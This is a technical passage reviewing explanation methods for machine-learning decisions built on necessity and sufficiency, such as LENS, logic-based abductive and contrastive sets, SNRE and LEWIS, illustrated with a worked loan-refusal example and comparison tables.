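Watson and colleagues call their procedure LENS (Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency). The user supplies four things:

- **A model with two possible outputs.** A numerical output needs a cut-off. An applicant is more likely to ask why her credit score is below 700 than why it has its exact value.
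- **A context.** This is the probability distribution from which LENS draws cases. It combines the case in question with some reference, such as all successful applicants.
- **A finite list of factors.** One factor could be "low income and a missed payment". Factors may also concern information that the model never receives, such as race, so an applicant could use them to check the bank for bias.
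- **An order of preference among the factors.** Usually shorter factors come before longer ones, but the order can reflect one person's circumstances. Anne, the applicant in the paper's running example, has just started a job and would rather save more than leave it for a degree.

The user also sets a threshold τ. A factor is τ-minimal if its sufficiency is at least τ and no preferred factor also reaches τ. The search then runs as follows:

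1. Draw cases from the context and record the model's decision on each.
2. Sort the factors so that preferred ones come first.
3. Take the next factor, and skip it if the list of accepted factors already holds one that ranks ahead of it.
4. Otherwise compute its sufficiency, which is the share of cases with this factor that have the outcome. Accept it if this reaches τ.
5. After the last factor, compute the cumulative necessity of the accepted ones, which is their converse necessity when any one of them counts.

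For the loan, the factors are the fifteen non-empty subsets of the applicant's four facts. The search takes smaller sets before the larger sets that contain them, and replaces every fact outside the set with a coin toss. At τ = 0.9 no single fact passes; the highest score is 0.625, for low income. Among the pairs, {I,M} scores 1 and passes, while {I,S} and {I,G} score 0.75 and the remaining three score 0.5. The search skips {I,M,S} and {I,M,G} because they contain {I,M}. It accepts {I,S,G}, which scores 1, rejects {M,S,G}, which scores 0.5, and skips the full set.

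| Threshold τ | Minimal sufficient sets | Sets scored | Sets skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | {I,M} and {I,S,G} | 12 | 3 |
| 0.7 | {I,M}, {I,S} and {I,G} | 11 | 4 |
| 0.6 | {I} | 8 | 7 |

The applicant would get a different explanation at each threshold. At 0.9 the bank would tell her that two sets of facts were each enough for a refusal: her low income and missed payment, and her low income, small savings and lack of a guarantor. At 0.7 it would say that low income was enough together with any one of the other facts, although a quarter of the people with low income and small savings get a loan. At 0.6 it would mention only her income, although the model approves 37.5% of people with low incomes. A lower threshold makes the sets smaller but not always fewer, and an explanation could mislead her if it doesn't state the threshold.

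The answer depends on the context as well as the threshold. Watson and colleagues often draw the reference from cases with the opposite decision. If the bank draws its replacement facts only from approved applicants, low income scores 5/11 (0.45), and {I,S} and {I,G} each score 7/11 (0.64). A threshold of 0.7 gives {I,M} and {I,S,G}, and 0.6 gives {I,M}, {I,S} and {I,G}. If the reference is one ideal applicant with no adverse facts, every set scores 0 or 1, so the answer is {I,M} and {I,S,G} at every threshold.

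Cumulative necessity should help the user choose the threshold τ, because a higher τ admits fewer factors, which may cover fewer of the routes to the outcome. It doesn't help with that choice in the loan example, where the accepted sets cover all five kinds of refused applicant in every row of the table. But it does show what a partial answer would leave out. Reporting only {I,M} would cover four of the five kinds, and reporting only {I,S,G} would cover two.

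Watson and colleagues prove that LENS is sound and complete if it has the exact sufficiency scores, meaning that it returns all the τ-minimal factors and no others. This holds because the search considers every factor on the user's list and skips only those that cannot qualify. The guarantee is therefore relative to the user's list, context and order. When LENS has to estimate the scores from samples, it accepts a factor only if a binomial test rejects the hypothesis that the true score is below τ. Watson and colleagues also prove that no other method with the same rate of false acceptances finds more of the τ-minimal factors. At τ = 0.9 and a 5% error rate, even a set that has led to a refusal in every draw needs 29 draws to pass the test.

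Watson and colleagues' theory requires the preference order to be complete, meaning that it ranks any two factors against each other. Only the top-ranked factor above the threshold, and any that tie with it, would then be τ-minimal. But in their experiments, they rank factors by whether one contains the other. This order is incomplete because it leaves {I,M} and {I,S,G} unranked, so LENS can return both.

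As with exact Shapley values, the computation is slow because of the number of sets, which exceeds a billion at thirty features. Watson and colleagues reply that the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no known method avoids very rapid growth in running time) only in the worst case, and that checking sets in a suitable order prunes the search. Pruning helps most when some small set passes early. In the loan example, at τ = 0.9, it avoided checking only three of the fifteen sets.

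They also argue that a list of hundreds of factors would be no use to a human reader, so one should first group the raw inputs into a few meaningful parts. For emails, they used parts such as the sender, the subject line and the first sentence. This is sensible for emails, where the parts are obvious, but harder to apply to images, which they concede LENS can't handle without substantial data preparation.

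### Attributions, anchors and recourse as special cases

The claim that LENS unifies other tools rests on several propositions, each of which requires a particular context. For the link with Shapley values, the context must keep a random subset of the applicant's features and draw the rest from the same replacement distribution as the Shapley tool. LENS then scores the same subsets as that tool, but reports them individually instead of averaging over them.

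Anchors, a tool from the makers of LIME, looks for a rule that is true of the case and nearly guarantees the model's output. A rule's precision is the share of altered cases satisfying it that get the same output. Watson and colleagues prove that precision equals sufficiency if both methods draw the altered cases in the same way. The methods then choose differently among the rules that reach the threshold. Anchors looks for the one with the largest coverage, the share of all cases that the rule fits. With exact figures and a threshold of 0.9, it would return only {I,M}, which fits a quarter of applicants, not {I,S,G}, which fits an eighth.

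For counterfactual explanations, one starts from the refused applicant and replaces some of her values with reference values. The best counterfactual is the cheapest factor c that is sufficient for the opposite decision:

$$c^*=\arg\min_{c}\ \text{cost}(c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad PS(c,\,1-y)\ge\tau$$

Here PS is LENS's sufficiency score, not Pearl's, and 1−y is the opposite decision. This requires factors that specify the new values and a cost function that ranks changes by the person's preferences. If each changed fact costs the applicant one unit, the lowest-cost change is a higher income. If a higher income costs her five units, a clean payment record plus either larger savings or a guarantor costs less, at two units. A standard distance measure gives the right answer only if it happens to match her costs.

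### How LENS compares with the existing tools

Watson and colleagues first compared LENS with SHAP on 50 cases from a German credit dataset and 25 emails from a spam dataset. For each k from 1 to 9, they took SHAP's top k features and the best LENS set of the same size, and measured how often keeping each set preserved the prediction. LENS scored higher on average at every size. This was almost certain, because LENS can choose SHAP's top k features and selects sets by the same measure used in the comparison. The result does show that the k features with the highest individual scores need not be the best set of that size.

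The comparison with Anchors is more informative because Anchors has the same goal. On 100 German credit cases with a threshold of 0.9, the rules from Anchors fell below the threshold in 14% of cases, while the LENS sets always reached it. Anchors guarantees its precision only with a certain probability, and its default setting allows a 10% chance of failure. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that Anchors might match LENS with a stricter setting, but they expect most people to use the default.

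They also tried both tools on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It wrongly classified the fragment "read book forget movie" as positive. They removed words by replacing them with "plate", because the model treated the usual marker for an unknown word as positive. LENS found that "read", "forget" and "movie" were together sufficient for the positive label, and that replacing any one of them made the label negative. Anchors gave a two-word rule with a precision of 0.94. For a negative fragment of seven words, the Anchors rule used six of them, whereas LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough. These are two hand-picked examples, and the need for "plate" shows how much such results can depend on the replacement word.

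The third comparison was with DiCE, on 50 people from a census dataset about income. LENS found lower-cost changes for the great majority, and DiCE found no minimal option that LENS had missed. One of the 50 was an unmarried 42-year-old government worker with a high-school education. DiCE gave five suggestions, which changed between two and six features each, cost between 3.2 and 11.6, and all included education. LENS found that changing education alone or marital status alone was enough, at a cost of 1 each. Its other three suggestions had to avoid both features and cost over 12. Few people would consider getting married an easy way to change a prediction about their income, so the low cost shows mainly that the cost function didn't represent anyone's preferences.

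The final example tested advice for a 23-year-old man whom a credit model had rated unfavourably. When the features were treated as independent, the options included having a more skilled job, or being 34 with different savings. Watson and colleagues then fitted a causal model, in which age affects other features, and the option with the lowest cost score became being 24, at 0.07. Changing a feature early in the causal chain can also change later ones. But they set τ to 0 for this example, so an option could qualify even if it rarely worked, and the man could not rely on turning 24 to get a loan.

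### The exact version and its duality

If τ is 1 and every combination of values counts as possible, the estimates disappear and the problem becomes one of pure logic. Researchers in this tradition ask two questions about a case v with decision c from a model κ. "Why this decision?" asks for a minimal sufficient set X, also known as an abductive explanation. "Why not another?" asks for a minimal flip set Y, also known as a contrastive explanation. The sets must satisfy, respectively,

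$$\forall x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in X}(x_i=v_i)\Bigr]\rightarrow \kappa(x)=c,\qquad \exists x:\ \Bigl[\bigwedge_{j\notin Y}(x_j=v_j)\Bigr]\wedge\kappa(x)\neq c$$

If the features in X keep their values, the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. If all the features outside Y keep their values, some new values for the features in Y change the decision. Either kind of set is minimal if removing any feature would make it fail its condition. A minimal set need not be the smallest, so {I,S,G} is minimal even though {I,M} has fewer features.

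The loan applicant's minimal flip sets are {I}, {M,S} and {M,G}. The pair {S,G} is not a flip set, because larger savings and a guarantor don't change the decision while the missed payment remains. The minimal sufficient sets are {I,M} and {I,S,G}.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flip sets, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in the family. In the loan example, the minimal flip sets are {I}, {M,S} and {M,G}. A hitting set must contain I, along with either M or both S and G, so the minimal ones are {I,M} and {I,S,G}. In the other direction, a set that hits both {I,M} and {I,S,G} must contain either I, or M together with S or G, which gives back {I}, {M,S}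 and {M,G}.

If a kept set shares no fact with some flip set, every fact in that flip set is free to change, so the decision can change and the kept set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a kept set is not sufficient, changing some of the other facts can alter the decision, so those other facts contain a flip set that the kept set misses. A kept set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares at least one fact with every flip set. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on fault diagnosis. In their version, the applicant's four facts contradict the statement "the model does not refuse her". The minimal sufficient sets are the smallest groups of facts that preserve the contradiction, and the minimal flip sets are the smallest groups whose removal ends it.

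It follows that a fact belongs to every minimal sufficient set if changing it alone can flip the decision, as with low income. It also follows that a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal flip set, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states. The last digit of the applicant's phone number, for example, is in no set of either kind.

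A complete list of the sufficient sets for a decision determines the complete list of flip sets, so a full answer to "why this decision" also answers "why not the other". This holds without probabilities, a reference distribution or the assumption that features are independent. Watson and colleagues describe both questions in the same terms, but in their framework an answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

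The theorem depends on the threshold being 1. At 0.7, the loan's sufficient sets are {I,M}, {I,S} and {I,G}, and their minimal hitting sets are {I} and {M,S,G}. These are the minimal sets whose release brings the refusal rate below 0.7, but {M,S,G} is not a minimal flip set. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, prove a probabilistic duality of this kind for a modified threshold, an upper limit on the joint probability that a case has the kept facts and a different decision. The drawback is that adding any fact, even an irrelevant one, can lower this probability. For the loan, {M,S,G} and {I,S} both have a joint probability of 1/16, although the model refuses 50% of people with the first set of facts and 75% of those with the second.

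The theorem is also limited to the question "why not something else?" If the bank could refer an application to a human, a flip set might lead to a referral instead of a loan, and Ignatiev and colleagues say that their duality doesn't extend to questions about one particular alternative. The logic also treats every combination of values as possible. If low income always came with small savings, {I,G} would be sufficient for every real applicant, but the exact method would reject it because it considers applicants with low income and larger savings.

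The duality lists sets of facts without scoring or weighting them. {I,M} and {I,S,G} both guarantee a refusal, and the theorem gives no basis for calling the missed payment more important than small savings. Counting how many sets each fact belongs to would be a new scoring rule that needs its own defence, and some logicians object to Shapley scores because they can conflict with these sets.

Agreement between the sets and an attribution method therefore has to be measured. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones and took 100 random images. For each image, they pooled the pixels from the 100 smallest flip sets, about 60 of the 784 pixels on average, and compared them with the same number of top SHAP pixels. The overlap was 40%, and it was 60% on a second task, telling 3s from 5s. Both figures are far above chance. The flip sets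 also showed, as SHAP did not, that many pixels at the edge of an image could flip the decision by themselves, because the image generator sometimes left grey marks there and the model had learned to detect them.

### What exact sets cost to compute

One can find a single minimal sufficient set by starting with all the facts and trying to remove them one at a time, dropping a fact only if the remaining ones still guarantee the decision. For the loan this takes four checks. Trying the facts in the order I, M, S, G gives {I,S,G}, while trying S and G first gives {I,M}, so the explanation the applicant gets depends on the order.

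This shortcut works because adding facts to a fully sufficient set leaves it sufficient. At lower thresholds it can fail, as Izza and colleagues point out. Suppose a second applicant is like the first but has a guarantor, and the threshold is 0.6. Low income alone is sufficient, with a refusal rate of 0.625. But if the search first tries to remove the missed payment, the refusal rate for the remaining facts is only 0.5, so the search keeps the missed payment and ends at {I,M} without finding {I}. Checking a set is also harder in theory at lower thresholds. One counterexample refutes the claim that a set always leads to refusal, but testing whether it does so at least 90% of the time requires counting cases.

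Finding every set takes more work. Ignatiev and colleagues use the duality to do it. Their algorithm proposes a smallest hitting set of the flip sets found so far and asks a logic solver whether it is sufficient. If so, it goes on the list; if not, the solver's counterexample yields a new flip set. For the loan the proposals could run as follows:

| Proposed set | Sufficient? | What the algorithm learns |
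|---|---|---|
| none | no | flip set {I} |
| {I} | no | flip set {M,S} |
| {I,M} | yes | sufficient set {I,M} |
| {I,S} | no | flip set {M,G} |
| {I,S,G} | yes | sufficient set {I,S,G} |

No other candidate remains, so both lists are complete. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that modern solvers can do it in practice.

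Listing every minimal set is feasible for models made of small decision trees. Ignatiev and colleagues did so for every case in six datasets, using 50 trees per class, each three levels deep. The average time per case ranged from 0.1 to 17 seconds, and the slowest case took 193 seconds. The slowest dataset was German credit, where each person had an average of 59 minimal sufficient sets and 67 minimal flip sets. Few people would read 59 explanations of one loan decision, so someone still has to choose among them. For a single decision tree, flip sets are much easier to find than sufficient sets, and *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a method that finds all the flip sets in polynomial time.

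Neural networks are far more expensive. Each check requires a proof about the whole network, which is an NP-complete problem, and a minimal set takes about one check per input feature. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the cost by merging neurons that behave alike into a smaller network whose outputs are ranges. If the predicted class beats every other class across these ranges, the set is also sufficient for the original network. If not, their algorithm looks for a counterexample, tests it on the original network, and splits some of the merged neurons if the counterexample turns out to be false. They compared this with the standard exact method and with Anchors on 100 images from each of three collections:

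| Images | Anchors: share provably sufficient | Anchors: mean time | Standard exact method | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 25% | 0.56 s | 208 s | 122 s |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3% | 1.17 s | 1,838 s | 1,181 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 17% | 0.14 s | 23,504 s | 10,235 s |

The exact methods always returned sufficient sets, but they took nearly three hours per traffic sign even with the improvement. Anchors is designed for high precision on sampled cases and does not guarantee certainty, so its low percentages are less serious than they look. Still, they show that sampling can miss rare exceptions.

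"Sufficient" also has a weaker meaning, in which the other pixels can vary only within a small distance of their original values. Bassan and colleagues use this meaning, as does most recent work on neural networks. An exact guarantee of this kind means that small disturbances elsewhere in the image won't change the label, but larger ones still might.

Later work has extended the reach of these methods but has not removed the limit. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs one query per explanation instead of one per feature, but it produces a different type of explanation, and its running time grows faster with network depth. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) still takes about an hour per image on networks with tens of millions of parameters, and achieves that only on networks trained to be easy to verify. *FAME* (2026) gives the first approximate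 minimal sufficient sets for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10. Exact methods are intractable there, so it also estimates how much larger its sets might be than truly minimal ones.

Choosing a simpler model helps more than a faster algorithm. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) studies networks that add up the outputs of a separate small network for each feature. For these models, the number of verification queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and each query involves one small network. The paper concludes that the necessary verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models in general. A bank that scores loans with a modest set of decision trees can give its applicants exact explanations.

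## Choosing one set when necessity and sufficiency conflict

One decision can have dozens of minimal sufficient sets and minimal flip sets, but a bank will usually want to give a refused applicant only one. Ideally, that set would be both sufficient and necessary for the refusal. Two simple decision rules show why a short set often can't be both.

One bank refuses anyone who has either a missed payment or heavy debts. If an applicant has both problems, each is sufficient for her refusal, but neither is necessary, because the bank would have refused her for the other one. Another bank refuses only people who have both problems. For the same applicant, each problem is necessary there, because she would get the loan without it, but neither is sufficient. An explanation that names only one problem therefore can't meet the necessity condition at the first bank or the sufficiency condition at the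 second.

Naming both facts solves the problem here, but other rules require a choice between sets. Suppose a third bank refuses people who have low income (I) and a missed payment (M), or small savings (S) and no guarantor (G), and an applicant has all four. {I,M} is sufficient but not necessary, since the bank would still refuse her because of S and G. {I,S} is necessary, since changing both facts removes both grounds for refusal, but it is not sufficient. No pair is both necessary and sufficient.

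Watson and colleagues set a threshold for sufficiency and compute necessity afterwards. Several newer methods instead combine the two properties in one score and choose the set by optimising that score.

### Scoring a set by its effect on the output

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, ask two questions about a set of features S. If one keeps S and replaces everything else, does the output stay close to the model's output for this case? If one replaces S and keeps everything else, does the output fall back to its average? Their 2024 preprint defines a gap for each question:

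$$\Delta^{suf}(S)=|f(x)-f_S(x)|,\qquad \Delta^{nec}(S)=|f_{S^c}(x)-f_\emptyset(x)|$$

Here f(x) is the output for the case, f_S(x) is the average that SHAP computes with S kept and everything else replaced, S^c is everything outside S, and f_∅(x) is the average with every feature replaced. A gap of 0 means that the set has the property completely. With coin tosses as the reference, {I,M} has a sufficiency gap of 0 at the original bank, because the model refuses everyone with those two facts. Its necessity gap is 0.19, because the refusal rate is 0.5 when only the small savings and the missing guarantor are kept and 0.3125 when every feature is replaced.

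Unlike the but-for test, this definition counts a set as necessary if the output returns to its average without the set, whether or not the decision changes. The choice of reference therefore matters a lot, as in the first two banks. The table scores the missed payment alone, using either coin tosses or an ideal applicant with no problems as the reference.

| Rule | Reference | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap |
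|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem leads to refusal | Ideal applicant | 0 | 1 |
| Only both together lead to refusal | Ideal applicant | 1 | 0 |
| Either problem leads to refusal | Coin tosses | 0 | 0.25 |
| Only both together lead to refusal | Coin tosses | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the replacement facts come from the ideal applicant, the gaps match the everyday verdicts. When they come from coin tosses, the necessity gap is the same at both banks, although the missed payment passes the but-for test at only one of them. A coin toss leaves the missed payment in place half the time, so it is a weaker change than removing the missed payment.

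### One objective with a weight

Bharti and colleagues look for the set of at most τ features that minimises a weighted average of the two gaps:

$$\Delta^{uni}(S,\alpha)=\alpha\,\Delta^{suf}(S)+(1-\alpha)\,\Delta^{nec}(S)$$

At α = 1 only sufficiency counts, and at α = 0 only necessity does. In between, if the combined gap is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1−α). These limits can be loose. With α = 0.9 and a combined gap of 0.05, the necessity gap could still be 0.5.

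At the third bank, with an ideal applicant as the reference, {I,M} has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1, so its combined gap is 1−α. {I,S} has a sufficiency gap of 1 and a necessity gap of 0, so its combined gap is α. If the explanation can have only two facts, the bank reports a sufficient pair when the weight α is above one half and a necessary pair when it is below. At exactly one half, all six possible pairs tie at 0.5.

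If the bank allows three facts, the conflict disappears, because {I,M,S} and every other set of three are both sufficient and necessary. Bharti and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a sufficient set and a necessary set each have a gap of at most ε, and each keeps its property no matter how many features are added, then their union has a combined gap of at most ε and fewer features than the sum of the two sets' sizes. If one of the sets contains the other, the larger one is both sufficient and necessary.

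The union is smaller than the two sizes added together because the sets must overlap. If they did not, keeping everything outside the necessary set would keep the whole sufficient set and drop the whole necessary set. The output would then be close to both f(x) and the average. This is possible only if f(x) and the average are within 2ε of each other, but the theorem requires ε to be less than half the distance between them.

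The theorem guarantees that the union is both sufficient and necessary, but not that it is the smallest such set. At the original bank, {I,M} is sufficient and {M,S} is necessary, so their union has three facts, although {I,M} alone is already both. The theorem also assumes that a sufficient or necessary set remains so when features are added. This can fail when some features count in the applicant's favour, as a guarantor does.

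### Conditional independence and Shapley values

The two gaps have a statistical meaning if the replacement values come from people who share the kept features and the model's output equals the true average outcome for people with the same features as the input. A small sufficiency gap then means that, once we know the features in S, learning the rest changes the outcome we expect very little. A small necessity gap means that knowing only the features outside S gives an expected outcome close to the overall average. Bharti and colleagues describe these as approximate conditional independence relations. They are weaker than full independence because they concern averages at one person's values.

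This reading measures the information in the features, which is not the same as what the model uses. In the earlier population, low income and small savings always go together, so if we replace the applicant's income but keep her savings, the new income is always low and the refusal rate stays at 1. Low income therefore gets the worst possible necessity gap, even though the original bank refuses only applicants with low income. The pair {I,S} has a gap of only 0.125.

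The link to Shapley values treats S as one player and all the other features together as a second player. A set of features earns more the closer its average output comes to f(x). With equal weights, the triangle inequality gives

$$\phi_S\;\ge\;|f(x)-f_\emptyset(x)|-\Delta^{uni}\!\left(S,\tfrac12\right)$$

so a set with a small combined gap is guaranteed a large Shapley value. This is the value of a whole set in a game with two players, and it differs from the sum of its features' SHAP scores. For {I,M} at the original bank it is 0.594, while the two SHAP scores add up to 0.573. Watson and colleagues' result about Shapley values concerns single features.

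The preprint states the inequality for any weight α but proves it only for α = 1/2. The first bank is a counterexample for larger weights. With an ideal applicant as the baseline, the missed payment has a Shapley value of 0.5, but the inequality would require at least 0.8 when α = 0.8. The second bank is a counterexample for weights below 1/2.

### What the experiments found

Bharti and colleagues first tested how much the best set depends on α, the weight given to sufficiency. They used synthetic regression data and a random forest that predicts whether Californians earn more than $50,000, both with ten features. For 100 new cases, they allowed up to three, six or nine features in the set and measured how far the best set moved from the purely necessary one as α rose. With three features, the sets changed steadily. With six, they changed quickly as soon as sufficiency had any weight, then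 more slowly. With nine, the regression sets stayed nearly the same until α passed 0.8 and then changed sharply, while the income sets changed steadily, much as they did with three features.

In the image experiments, Bharti and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Grad-CAM and h-Shap, four common attribution methods that score pixels. They turned the scores into sets by keeping the pixels that scored above a threshold, then compared these sets with masks optimised directly for sufficiency, necessity or both.

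| | Brain scans | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Detect bleeding | Detect a smile |
| Images explained | 20 | 100 |
| Did the attribution methods find sufficient sets? | Many did at thresholds below 0.1, none consistently above it | Many did, about as well as the optimised masks |
| Did they find necessary sets? | None | None |

The preprint plots the gaps on a logarithmic scale and describes the differences in words, so it is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how far each one fell short. The comparison also favours the optimised masks, because it scores them on the quantities they minimise. It still shows that a high attribution score is not evidence of necessity.

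On the brain scans, the sufficient masks marked one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them, since one was enough for a positive result. The necessary masks included at least part of every area, a difference that matters to a doctor. For faces, the sufficient mask covered only the mouth. When Bharti and colleagues kept everything else and generated new mouths, the faces still smiled, because the eyes and dimples still showed a smile. The necessary mask included the eyes and dimples too, and when they also replaced these, half of the generated faces had no smile.

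This kind of necessity may have little to do with the decision. When the researchers masked every area of bleeding in one scan, the model's output fell to about 0.64, which is also its output for the average training image, so the mask counts as necessary. But with a cut-off of one half, the model would still report bleeding. Bharti and colleagues say that the choice of reference affects the explanations. They leave a principled way of choosing one to future work and also call for user studies.

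### Masks for time series

Two 2026 proposals use Pearl's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) instead of two gaps. *Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series, such as heart or brain recordings, with a mask that selects some of the time steps in some of the signals. The method keeps the selected parts and replaces the rest with random values typical of the training data, then does the reverse. A mask's PNS is the probability that the prediction stays the same after the first replacement and changes after the second.

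Because optimising this probability directly costs too much, their method, TimePNS, works in two stages:

1. It learns a sparse, smooth mask that preserves the prediction, along with a model of hidden factors that influence one another over time and generate the recording.
2. It changes one hidden factor at one time step, works out the effects on later steps, and rebuilds the recording. The drop in the predicted class's probability then measures how necessary that factor was, and these drops are used to refine the mask.

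The second stage avoids changing raw values to ones that could not occur in a real recording. However, it tests factors one at a time, so, like the but-for test, it can miss two factors when the prediction would change only if both were altered. A separate training term that rewards preserving the prediction should stop the method from discarding both.

Ma and colleagues' motivating example is hard to reconcile with the first bank. In a recording of a heart attack, some signals have a raised stretch while others have a dip. Ma and colleagues write that either pattern alone preserves the prediction, but that masking the raised stretch changes it. If the dip were sufficient whatever the rest of the recording looked like, masking the raised stretch would not change the prediction. Both statements can hold only if the rest of the recording counts against a heart attack. Keeping only the dip replaces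 that contrary evidence with random values, while masking the raised stretch leaves it in place.

On three synthetic datasets in which the truly predictive regions are known, TimePNS had the best area under the precision-recall curve (0.746 against 0.688 for the next best method on the hardest dataset). But despite its better ranking, it recovered less of the true region than TimeX++, a method aimed at sufficiency, on all three datasets (a recall score of 0.316 against 0.333 on the hardest). This is surprising for a method meant to keep everything the model needs.

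On three real datasets, removing the parts that TimePNS selected hurt predictions more than removing the parts that rival methods selected. In one epilepsy recording, each method selected half of the data, which was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing the selection lowered the model's confidence by 0.001 for TimeX, 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. TimeX's selection was therefore sufficient but not necessary, though this is a single case. The main limitation that Ma and colleagues acknowledge is the computation that the repeated interventions require.

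### Regions of inputs and outputs

*Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* explains a model's general behaviour instead of one person's result. Its method, SNRE, learns a region A of the inputs and a region B of the outputs, such that inputs inside A give outputs in B and inputs outside A don't. It scores a pair of regions by drawing one input from inside A and another, independently, from outside:

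$$PNS(A,B)=P(f(X)\in B\mid X\in A)\times P(f(X)\notin B\mid X\notin A)$$

The boundary of A is a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse, and a learned mask drops features that don't help. In principle, a bank could use A to tell applicants which combinations of income and savings lead to refusal, and that other combinations rarely do.

This product differs from Pearl's PNS, which compares what would happen to the same person with and without the cause. For the missed payment at the original bank, the two rates are 0.5 and 0.875, so the product is 0.44, while Pearl's PNS is 0.375. The product also gives a score of 0.21 to the last digit of the applicant's phone number, a digit the model ignores. During training, SNRE averages the product over different values of the unselected features, which would reduce the phone digit's score to 0. But the PNS figures in the paper's main comparison match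 the plain product of the two rates, up to rounding and averaging.

The comparison covers 17 other methods on four datasets:

| Dataset | SNRE: sufficiency rate | SNRE: necessity rate | SNRE: PNS | Best other method: PNS | LENS: PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.250 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.454 |
| Phishing websites | 0.966 | 0.984 | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.467 |
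| German credit | 0.882 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.507 |

SNRE came first on every dataset, but its lead on German credit is about the size of the variation between runs. On the mushroom data, LENS, Watson and colleagues' search, had a sufficiency rate of 0.519 and a necessity rate of 0.482. These add up to about 1, as they would for a region unrelated to the prediction. Ten of the 17 methods scored between 0.25 and 0.28 on that dataset. LENS reports sets of facts for individual cases, and the experimenters had to convert its output into a single box of feature ranges. Its low score may reflect that conversion more than the quality of its explanations.

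SNRE can also improve its score by changing which predictions it explains. In a toy example, it raised the lower limit of the output region from about 0.5 to close to 1, which removed the uncertain cases. An applicant refused with a probability of 0.6 would then fall outside the region. Users can avoid this by fixing the output region in advance, as the main comparison did. The explanations can also be hard to read, since a quadratic boundary over ten features has up to 66 coefficients. In the paper's two case studies, developers used the regions to track changes after further training and to choose which data to label.

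### What the combined number hides

The first two banks call for opposite advice. At the first, the applicant gains nothing by clearing up her missed payment unless she also reduces her debts. At the second, clearing it up is enough to get the loan. Here are the scores for the missed payment, with an ideal applicant as the reference in the first four rows and coin tosses in the last two:

| Score for the missed payment | First bank (either problem) | Second bank (both problems) |
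|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency gap | 0 | 1 |
| Necessity gap | 1 | 0 |
| Combined gap, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pearl's PNS | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the two region rates | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every combined score is the same at both banks, and only the separate gaps differ. Changing the weight would make the combined gaps differ too, but the bank would then be deciding in advance which kind of failure matters more. The same problem appears in real data. On German credit, one rule-learning method had a sufficiency rate of 0.985 and a necessity rate of 0.590, and another had 0.606 and 0.869. Their PNS scores, 0.582 and 0.527, are similar, although the first method's rule misses many of the ways to reach the outcome and the second's often leads to a different outcome.

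Reporting both numbers takes no extra computation, since all of these methods have to compute both anyway. A logical approach avoids the trade-off. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* starts from the "complete reason" for a decision, a formula that captures why the model made it, and derives both the sufficient and the necessary reasons from that formula. For the first bank's applicant, the complete reason is "missed payment or heavy debts", and for the second bank's it is "missed payment and heavy debts". This approach needs no weight or reference distribution. But for a person with dozens of minimal sufficient sets, the formula would be far too long to read. The bank would still have to pick one set, and it should tell her whether that set was enough to get her refused or whether changing it would get her the loan.

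## Estimating the scores from past decisions and a causal diagram

The scores so far come from a loan rule that anyone can run, applied to a population generated by coin tosses. An outside auditor may have only the bank's past applications and decisions. The bank can run its own model on any input, but the model can't show whether an applicant who earned more would also have saved more. *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that estimates Pearl's three probabilities from past decisions and a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each feature to every feature it directly affects.

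### One sentence form and three scores

Every LEWIS explanation fills in the same sentence: for people with these features and this decision, the decision would have been the other one with probability p if this feature had had that value. Galhotra and colleagues call this a probabilistic contrastive counterfactual. Write o for approval and o′ for refusal, x for the better of two values of a feature and x′ for the worse, and k for the context, meaning the other features that the people in question share. The scores are

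$$NEC=P(o'_{x'}\mid x,o,k),\qquad SUF=P(o_x\mid x',o',k),\qquad NESUF=P(o_x,\;o'_{x'}\mid k)$$

The three scores are Pearl's probabilities of necessity, of sufficiency and of both, restricted to a context and with approval as the outcome. The necessity score (NEC) therefore applies to approved people, the sufficiency score (SUF) to refused people, and the combined score (NESUF) to everyone in the context.

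The necessity and sufficiency scores swap names when we explain a refusal instead of an approval. At the original bank, a clean payment record has a sufficiency score of 0.75 for approval, so the missed payment's probability of necessity for refusal is also 0.75.

In the paper's running example, a model trained on the German credit data refuses Maeve a loan and approves one for Irrfan. Maeve's sufficiency score for the purpose of the loan is 28%, so a loan for furniture would have had a 28% chance of approval. Irrfan's necessity score for credit history is 53%, so a worse history would have had a 53% chance of leading to refusal.

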